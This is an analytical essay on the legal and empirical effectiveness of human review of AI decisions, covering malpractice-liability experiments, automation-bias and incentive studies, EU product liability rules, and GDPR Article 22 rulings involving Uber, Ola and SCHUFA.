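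A human reviewer's signature may help the firm win in court. Suppose a patient sues a hospital for $2 million over a misread scan. If software had read the scan alone, she would have an 80% chance of winning, because jurors dislike the idea. If a radiologist signed the report, she would have to show that the radiologist was careless, and her chance would fall to 50%. The hospital's expected bill would drop from $1.6 million to $1 million, even though it would still have to pay for its radiologist's mistake. These percentages are invented, but when a firm employs its reviewers, their signatures save it money only if they make courts more lenient.

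### Is agreeing with the machine safer?

Researchers have tested a related question, how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first such experiment, run in March 2020 with a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusually high one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher score implied less liability. The researchers analysed the responses of the 1,356 people who passed comprehension checks.

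Doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and those who rejected it scored 3.87. Doctors who rejected the advice also gave an unusual treatment, so the gap combines the effects of both choices. The table separates these effects by grouping the results by the dose the patient received. It covers the original experiment and a repetition that added German participants, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

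| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In 2020, doctors gained 1.22 points when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose they gave, but only 0.68 points for giving the standard dose. By 2023 the American pattern was the same, but the AI's agreement added 0.42 points, about a third as much. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly describe their result as a replication, but the AI's agreement protected doctors much less than it had in 2020.

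The German doctors are relevant because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were the most lenient group overall and gave some weight to the AI's advice, but only 248 took part across the four stories, so their individual scores are rough.

In the stories where the doctor accepted the advice, it was wrong for that patient. American participants in both rounds were therefore more lenient towards doctors who followed bad advice than towards doctors who overruled good advice. The pressure to agree was strongest when the software recommended standard care. When it recommended the high dose, the 2026 researchers found that judgments of doctors who accepted and rejected the advice were statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference was smaller than a medium-sized effect. Doctors therefore have little legal reason to follow software that recommends unusual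 treatment.

This kind of bias makes review less useful without making it nominal. Suppose courts would hold liable 40% of doctors who followed wrong advice and 70% of those who overruled correct advice, and the harm is equally bad either way. A doctor who cared only about liability would overrule the software when she was at least 64% sure it was wrong (0.7 ÷ 1.1). If the two liability rates were equal, 50% would be enough. She still has a reason to look at the case, because she might find something decisive, but she would follow some advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

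Jurors may be more likely to side against a radiologist who missed something that AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about patients suing radiologists over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Nearly 75% did when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not.

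Making the same mistake as the AI thus protected the radiologist only slightly, while dismissing a correct warning hurt the radiologist's defence. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as nearly perfect. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the software wrongly marked a scan as normal reduced support for the patient from half to a third. A hospital that measures its software's errors may therefore have a better defence, as well as the figures it needs to check whether its reviewers catch those errors.

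Liability pushes radiologists mostly towards agreeing with an AI's alarms. Confirming a false alarm usually leads to another scan, which the patient or an insurer pays for, while dismissing a true one may lead to a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the cost of disagreeing with AI is too high and that patients bear it through unnecessary tests. Bank staff checking fraud alerts might behave similarly. Someone who clears a flagged payment will have to explain it if the payment turns out to be fraudulent, but an innocent customer whose payment they block is unlikely to sue.

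### What jurors make of a second look

Bernstein's group returned to the brain scan in a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. This time the AI always flagged the scan correctly and the radiologist always dismissed the flag. The 282 participants read accounts that differed only in the procedure. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

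The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which had different participants. The extra read removed almost all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

This gives some reason to hope that liability can reward real review. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the participants were reacting to how the work was done. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers also expect a first read without AI to reduce automation bias, and suggest that jurors may see a single read as passive deference to the machine. Double reading takes longer, but a hospital could weigh the extra time against smaller payouts.

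A hospital could also try to get the benefit without the work. If the radiologist clicks "no bleed" before opening the AI's result, the file will show two reads. Participants in the study had no reason to doubt that both reads were genuine. None of these experiments described a reviewer who approved the output in ten seconds, so they don't show how forgiving jurors would be if they knew the review was nominal. Participants also read short summaries and didn't hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, though Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict influences the settlement.

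### Logs can prove care or neglect

Whether a jury could recognise a nominal review depends on what was recorded. Software can log when a radiologist opened a scan, how long they viewed it, and whether they changed their report after seeing the AI's output. Some hospitals already store the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

Such records help defend a careful reviewer but are evidence against a careless one. Sokol advises doctors to write down why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to have a better reason than the software's output alone. A log of the man with 400 loan refusals a day would show that he spent an average of 72 seconds on each file and opened no documents. A lawyer for one refused borrower could also use it to find the other 399 refused that day.

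A firm in his employer's position might prefer not to record viewing times at all. American courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, but they don't usually penalise a firm for never creating a record that no law required. The more clearly such records would reveal nominal review, the more reason the firm has not to create them.

A careless hospital might not benefit for long from keeping no log of its reviews. Suppose a hospital loses 40% of cases when its log shows a ten-minute review, 90% when it shows a ten-second review, and 60% when it has no log. Only careful hospitals will then keep logs. But if courts notice that the hospitals without logs are mostly careless, those hospitals' loss rate should rise from 60% towards the 90% that careless hospitals would face with logs.

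This depends on courts seeing enough cases to notice the pattern, but a jury sees only one. It also assumes that each hospital is consistently careful or careless. A hospital that averages ten minutes a scan will have some thirty-second reviews from busy nights, and those are more likely to lead to injuries. Its lawyers may advise against logging even though most reviews are good. Legislation can remove this choice by requiring the logs, or by making their absence count against the defendant.

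### The liability law the EU dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to preserve and disclose evidence. If a claimant showed that a firm had broken certain duties, a court could have presumed a causal link between the breach and what the AI did. One of those duties was to allow effective human oversight (Henderson Chambers, *New EU liability rules on AI*, 2022), so a company that had made its system impossible to supervise would have been easier to sue.

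The same proposal contained an exemption that could have rewarded firms for merely having a person sign off on AI output. According to cep's *AI Liability*, recital 15 meant the directive would not have applied where AI had merely provided information for a decision. The Commission reasoned that a claimant could trace the harm to a human decision in the ordinary way. A patient injured because a hospital let software clear brain scans alone could have used the directive. But if a radiologist had signed each report, the hospital could have argued that the software merely informed her. If that argument had succeeded, the patient could still have sued for negligence, but without the directive's help in proving it. This was a threshold rule, like the exemptions in the GDPR and California's privacy rules, though with a smaller reward for firms.

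The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), so there will be no rulings to show how courts would have applied it. The withdrawal leaves negligence to each member state's own law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

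### A manufacturer can't hide behind the reviewer

The EU kept its other reform, a new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, and some are late. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

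Article 13 is the most important provision for a company that relies on a human check. A manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If defective software and a careless radiologist together cause €600,000 of damage, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that. Under Article 15, no contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the patient.

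The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explain that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so warning the hospital is not enough. Manufacturers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and the recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A court could reasonably extend that to a radiologist who still has 200 scans to read that day.

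The human check may still help the manufacturer earlier, when the court decides whether the product was defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its purpose and how the manufacturer presents it. Software that misses one bleed in fifty might pass that test if sold to assist a radiologist but not if sold to replace one. Once the court has found a defect, however, the radiologist's signature does not reduce what the patient can claim. A court may reduce the damages when the overseer is also the victim, such as a car owner who ignored a prompt to take over, because Article 13 makes an exception for the injured person's own fault.

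Under the directive, missing evidence can also count against manufacturers. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product lacks logging functions that the law requires. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. But the record of how long the radiologist looked at the scan will often belong to the hospital, which is not usually the defendant in a product claim, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

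These rules partly address the worry that vendors will work less on accuracy once every customer must employ a reviewer. A vendor that must pay in full when its defective product injures someone has a reason to make its software accurate and to design a screen that lets a tired reviewer spot the remaining errors.

It has that reason only for the harms the directive covers, which are death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves either, though victims may have claims under other laws. The translator who was refused a loan because of another tenant's debt could not use the directive against the company that made the bank's software, even if nobody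 had read her file.

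## Can reviewers catch errors even when the firm wants them to?

The hypothetical lender's careful reviewers spent ten minutes on each file and caught 80% of the errors. If real reviewers caught only 30% in the same time, a firm could pay for careful review and still turn away most of the people its software wrongly refused, and better incentives for the firm would not fix that. Experiments can help distinguish reviewers' inability to catch errors from a firm's lack of incentive to have them caught, because the researcher sets the time, pay and information that an employer would normally control.

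### Why attentive people miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer adopts a wrong recommendation without checking it. Commission errors are easier to study, since a researcher can give people bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

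Anchoring is a pull towards the first figure a person sees. Researchers often measure it by the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist thinks 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving its advice a weight of 0.5. That can be sensible if the AI is as good as she is. Anchoring does harm when she gives bad advice as much weight as good advice. This weight can't be calculated for a reviewer who sees the recommendation straight away, because she never makes a first estimate. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

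Attention also tends to fall when errors are rare. According to The Parliament Magazine, the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. A loan officer who has confirmed 300 correct refusals in a row is in a similar position. Experiments rarely reproduce this, because researchers need many errors to get a result. In Dratsch's study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Reviewers of good software see far fewer errors, so they may well catch a smaller share of them than participants in experiments do.

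Explanations meant to help reviewers catch software's errors can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, with varying amounts of help from a fact-checking AI. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, showing its reasoning and verdict raised participants' accuracy when the verdict was right and lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Overall, these participants did no better than people without help.

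Participants did better when they saw only the web pages and quotations that the AI had found. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and was about the same as without help when it was wrong. The equivalent for a loan officer would be seeing the database entry itself instead of the software's statement that the applicant has unpaid debts.

Finally, reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree. According to Medical Economics, researchers have documented this among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Reviewers can also improve with practice. Jain's participants checked 75.1% of sentences correctly without help in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after more practice. Loan officers who only confirm the software's decisions don't get that practice. Their bank may not notice the loss of skill for years if its current reviewers learned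 to assess loans before the software arrived.

### Trained doctors given wrong advice

A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested people who had both training and time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors and left the recommendations unaltered for the other half.

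Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to gave the first group an average score of 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The AI's advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Around 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so some may never have seen the bad advice.

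These doctors had no employer counting their files, and bad advice still misled them. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much worse the second group did than it would have without AI. Part of the gap between the two groups may come from good advice helping the first.

An earlier experiment by Jabbour's team did include that comparison, and it showed that bad advice can make reviewers less accurate than no advice. Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own, according to McKnight's Senior Living. With a systematically biased AI, they diagnosed 61.7% correctly. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a gain that could be due to chance (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

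### Does more time help?

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The share matters to patients because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The experts first estimated each image without AI help and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on only about half the images.

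The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had started on the correct side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it pushed the resulting estimates further from the truth. Experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time.

The 7% figure looks small beside Dratsch's results partly because it is a share of all images, including those where the AI was right. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the line for a quarter of images, and the experts had originally judged four-fifths of those correctly. The AI could then have misled them on only 20% of all images, so 7% would mean that they gave way in about a third of those cases.

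The study had no group that estimated twice without AI, so some experts whose first estimate was close to 25% may have crossed that threshold by chance. Also, 7% of 560 estimates is only about 40 cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect of time pressure. The study is therefore weak evidence that a firm could safely cut the time spent on each file.

### Does better pay help?

Some of what looks like automation bias may be a reasonable response to pay. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a worker who can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and thinking costs λ in effort, the worker does best to accept whenever:

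chance the AI is right ≥ chance the worker is right − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one earns nothing, and avoiding the effort of thinking is worth 1.5p to the worker. The last term is then 1.5/6, or 0.25, so a worker who would be right 80% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 55% of the time. The worker's judgement is sound, and a larger reward for accuracy would change the behaviour.

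The researchers tested three pay schemes on 180 people recruited online, with 60 in each group. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. The first group earned 6p for each correct answer. The second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third also earned 3p, plus 6p for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

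| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Pay had a large effect on whether people accepted the AI's answer but almost none on how often they were right. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in accuracy, but these are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would not normally be significant with 60 people per group.

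Many people in the second group chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some presumably agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the bonus. A bank that paid loan officers for each "independent assessment" might likewise add steps to the process while the review remained nominal.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that a bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy in a larger experiment. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half could win an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was small and most people could expect to miss it, so this is not strong evidence against paying for accuracy.

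The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for valid figures. Incentives can't explain the difference, because the same people checked for every kind of error with the same pay. Each percentage is based on very few tables, since only four of the seven that counted towards the results contained an error.

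Training might help with errors of that kind. The bank's hurried reviewer did not know what a false address match looks like, but he could learn to recognize one. But the doctors in Pakistan show that general lessons about AI's weaknesses are not enough.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by trusting software too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well a person would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality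 and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left out both characteristics.

Each professional saw twelve pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some had no AI, some had the fair AI and some had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a person they chose had done. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

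The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion (a tendency to distrust automated advice) rather than automation bias.

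The recommendations still affected who got the job or loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead, and Italians were also disadvantaged. So a reviewer may often override an AI and still pass on its bias.

This is weaker evidence that reviewers can't catch errors than it first appears. The researchers had told the professionals about the generic AI's bias, and paid them for choosing strong performers but not for being fair. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A bank's reviewers might let discrimination through for the same reason, even if they could see it.

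Doctors also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to an AI model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found doctors and AI together did no better than AI alone. Doctors' habit of dismissing alerts from hospital software, covered in a later section, may be part of the same problem.

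### When the software improves

As software gets more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to find, and a larger share of their overrides are mistakes. The table shows how a reviewer would handle 10,000 decisions if she caught 80% of the wrong outputs but also overturned 5% of the correct ones.

| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong after review |
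|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 650 |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 475 | 575 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 515 |

Once the software's error rate falls below about 5.9%, she adds more errors than she removes. She could respond by overturning only the outputs she is almost certain are wrong. If she then caught 40% of errors, half her previous rate, and overturned 0.2% of correct outputs, her review would reduce the number of wrong decisions in the last row from 100 to about 80.

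She should be less cautious if missed errors do much more harm than mistaken overrides. If a missed brain bleed is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, her original approach is better, even at an error rate of 1%.

Jain and colleagues show how much a firm could gain from Moehring's idea of sending people only the cases where the software is unsure. Their fact-checking AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority verdict of several people was correct on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were correct on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people could see the web pages and quotations the AI had found.

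So people can improve on software that is better than they are overall. But this required several people to check each sentence, and an AI whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. It also left the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The percentages imply that about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences that nobody checked. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a bank using this method would have to treat its software's confident refusals as fully automated. The translator would get no human review if the software had high confidence that the other tenant's debt was hers.

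### What a firm can change

A bank could require loan officers to record their own view of an application before they see the software's recommendation. This should reduce anchoring and keep the officers in practice. But assessing each application by hand would use up most of the time the software saves, so the bank might do this only for large loans or uncertain cases.

The firm also decides how much work an override takes. In Beck's experiment, some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants did, including fewer that were wrong. Their accuracy was only negligibly lower, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The effect could be larger for the bank's hurried reviewer, who has to write to his manager to reverse a refusal. If the bank asked for a short reason either way, the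 two choices would at least take equal effort.

Choosing the right reviewers is harder. Rosbach's more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and participants in Beck's study who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, though they were more accurate overall. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. The people best able to resist bad advice may therefore also reject the most good advice, which does more harm as the software improves.

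Reviewers need feedback to learn when to trust the software. Professionals in the JRC study complained that they could not tell whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the JRC's full report, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases. A lender can do this for the loans it approves, but for refusals it would need to plant errors or approve some applications as a test.

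For some decisions, even unlimited data would not produce an agreed answer. An employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about what makes a ranking fair, and the company that made the software may have used a third definition. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without an agreed answer, it is hard to prove whether automation bias influenced an overseer, and says expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. A manager who accepts the software's ranking may have deferred to it, or may agree with the definition of fairness built into the software.

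## What have courts and regulators made of token review under GDPR Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The restriction does not apply if a person took a real part in the decision, so whether the bank lawfully refused the translator may depend on what its reviewer did in his 72 seconds. Several firms have had to defend such claims, mostly because drivers and loan applicants wanted to know how software had judged them.

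### What the article prohibits

The leading judgment on Article 22 from the EU's highest court is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The court held that the article applies only if there is a decision about a person, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on that person or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's own examples are automatic refusals of online credit applications and online recruitment without human intervention. The court read the article's "right" not to face such decisions as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

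A firm may still automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The firm must also tell people about the automation and give them meaningful information about its logic. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

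For the translator's bank, the options look like this:

| How the bank decides | What follows under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Software alone, no exception applies | The bank must stop |
| Software alone, an exception applies | The bank must explain the logic and offer human review to anyone who asks |
| Software plus a nominal reviewer | The same as software alone, if somebody can show that the review is nominal |
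| Software plus a meaningful reviewer | Nothing, though the rest of the GDPR still applies |

Article 22 therefore contains a threshold rule and a duty rule. The prohibition does not apply to the bank if a human is involved before the decision. A bank that openly automates its decisions must provide human review afterwards to people who ask for it.

Meeting the duty to review decisions on request can cost less than briefly reviewing every decision. The hypothetical lender spends $16,700 a year on ten-second reviews of 100,000 decisions. If it automated openly and 900 people asked for a review, spending ten careful minutes on each would cost $9,000. A lender that is sure an exception applies therefore saves nothing on wages by hiring a nominal reviewer. Nominal review is more tempting when no exception clearly applies, for instance because a regulator might think automation is convenient for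 the contract but not necessary. The lender may then be unable to use the software at all without a reviewer.

Firms also have a motive to stay outside Article 22 because they then don't have to explain their software's logic. The companies in all the main court cases below fought to keep that logic secret, and avoiding disclosure may have mattered more to them than the cost of reviewers.

### Regulators ruled out token involvement early

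The EU's data protection regulators addressed token review in guidelines written before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Amsterdam judgments discussed below, summarises the guidelines. Under them, a decision counts as fully automated unless the human involvement is meaningful. Symbolic involvement is not enough, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

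The bank's hurried reviewer would fail this test because he has to write to his manager to reverse a refusal. The bank could fix that on paper by changing his job description to give him authority over loans of this size and sending him on a half-day course about credit scoring. He would then have authority and some competence, but still only a little over a minute for each of his 400 refusals.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), went further in draft guidance that it opened for consultation in March 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that, under the draft, rubber-stamping does not qualify as human review, and reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when a case warrants it.

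The requirement to use the authority is harder to meet than the requirement to have it, because a new job description can't satisfy it. An inspector can also test it by planting errors. A reviewer who confirmed ten refusals based on those errors would have failed to overrule the software when he should have.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

Drivers in London brought the best-known case testing a firm's human reviewers. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. Supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, they sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, for information about how it had reached the decisions.

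Uber replied that people had made the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. According to Uber's account of the process in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then took the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, so either could prevent a deactivation. On paper, this was a far stronger form of human review than the bank's.

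In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of its team's work. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that Uber described this work as a thorough investigation by specialists. The court also rejected a claim about the software that allocates rides to drivers. No person was involved in allocating rides, but the court thought the effect on drivers was too small for Article 22 to apply.

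The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed both rulings in April 2023. It found that the deactivations were solely automated because Uber had not shown the team's review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

The two courts judged much the same procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the review team had done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand after a fraud signal. Nobody had contacted the drivers in the case, and Uber gave no examples or figures for other drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose accounts it had then kept open or closed based on the conversation.

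The court required the drivers to argue, and if necessary prove, that the decisions were solely automated. But Uber had to give unusually full reasons for denying it, because Uber held most of the information about any human involvement. Uber did not, so it lost the point without the drivers having to show what happened in Kraków. Zwenne (2024), a Leiden law professor, quotes the relevant passages in the lecture slides *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*.

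The court thus found that Uber failed to substantiate its claim, and Uber may have had diligent reviewers but prepared its case poorly. That seems unlikely, since a team that regularly cleared drivers should easily have found a few examples. Contact with drivers is also an imperfect sign of good review, because an employee could clear a driver from GPS records alone, or phone every driver and never change a decision. A firm might therefore add phone calls to win the next case without improving its reviews.

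Losing had little effect on Uber at first, because the drivers had asked for information and the court ordered Uber to provide it. According to Metikoš, the court granted most of the drivers' requests in the three linked cases it decided that day, but refused those of one driver. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight in general terms, and could not rely on trade secrecy to withhold everything.

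The District Court ruled in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reported that a further €4,000 would accrue for each day of delay. These penalties were for withholding the explanation, not for the token review itself.

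### When the score is already the decision

On the same day, the Court of Appeal used different reasoning against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's software gave drivers a fraud probability score, which marked them internally as suspicious or not. According to Zwenne's slides, the court treated the score as the automated decision, rather than anything Ola later did because of it. Ola used the score to decide whether to take further measures against a driver. A bad score also amounted to a serious accusation, and might lead to a report to the transport authority and the loss of the driver's taxi licence.

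This approach makes a nominal reviewer much less useful to the firm. Uber's drivers won because Uber could not show that its reviewers did anything. Under the Ola reasoning, a driver can argue that the harm began with the score, without disputing what the reviewers did. A court in The Hague had reasoned similarly in 2020 about SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people for possible fraud. It found that a flag significantly affected a person's private life, even though officials could not take enforcement action based on a flag alone.

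The CJEU adopted the same idea in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA case). A lender had refused a loan to OQ, a woman in Germany, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She thought some of the data was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to say which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

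SCHUFA pointed to the lender's staff as the human involved in the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that, in almost all cases, banks refuse applicants with poor scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the result depends heavily on that finding. A court that heard evidence that lenders often depart from the score could reach the opposite result.

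The judges worried that Article 22 could be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be left without an explanation of their score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

After this judgment, having a reviewer at the bank no longer settles whether Article 22 applies. The word "solely" now applies to how the agency makes the score, which involves no human. The bank's reviewer matters only because he may reduce the score's influence. If he approves whatever the score implies, that helps to show that the bank draws strongly on it. Zwenne comments that the test has changed from "solely" to "mainly".

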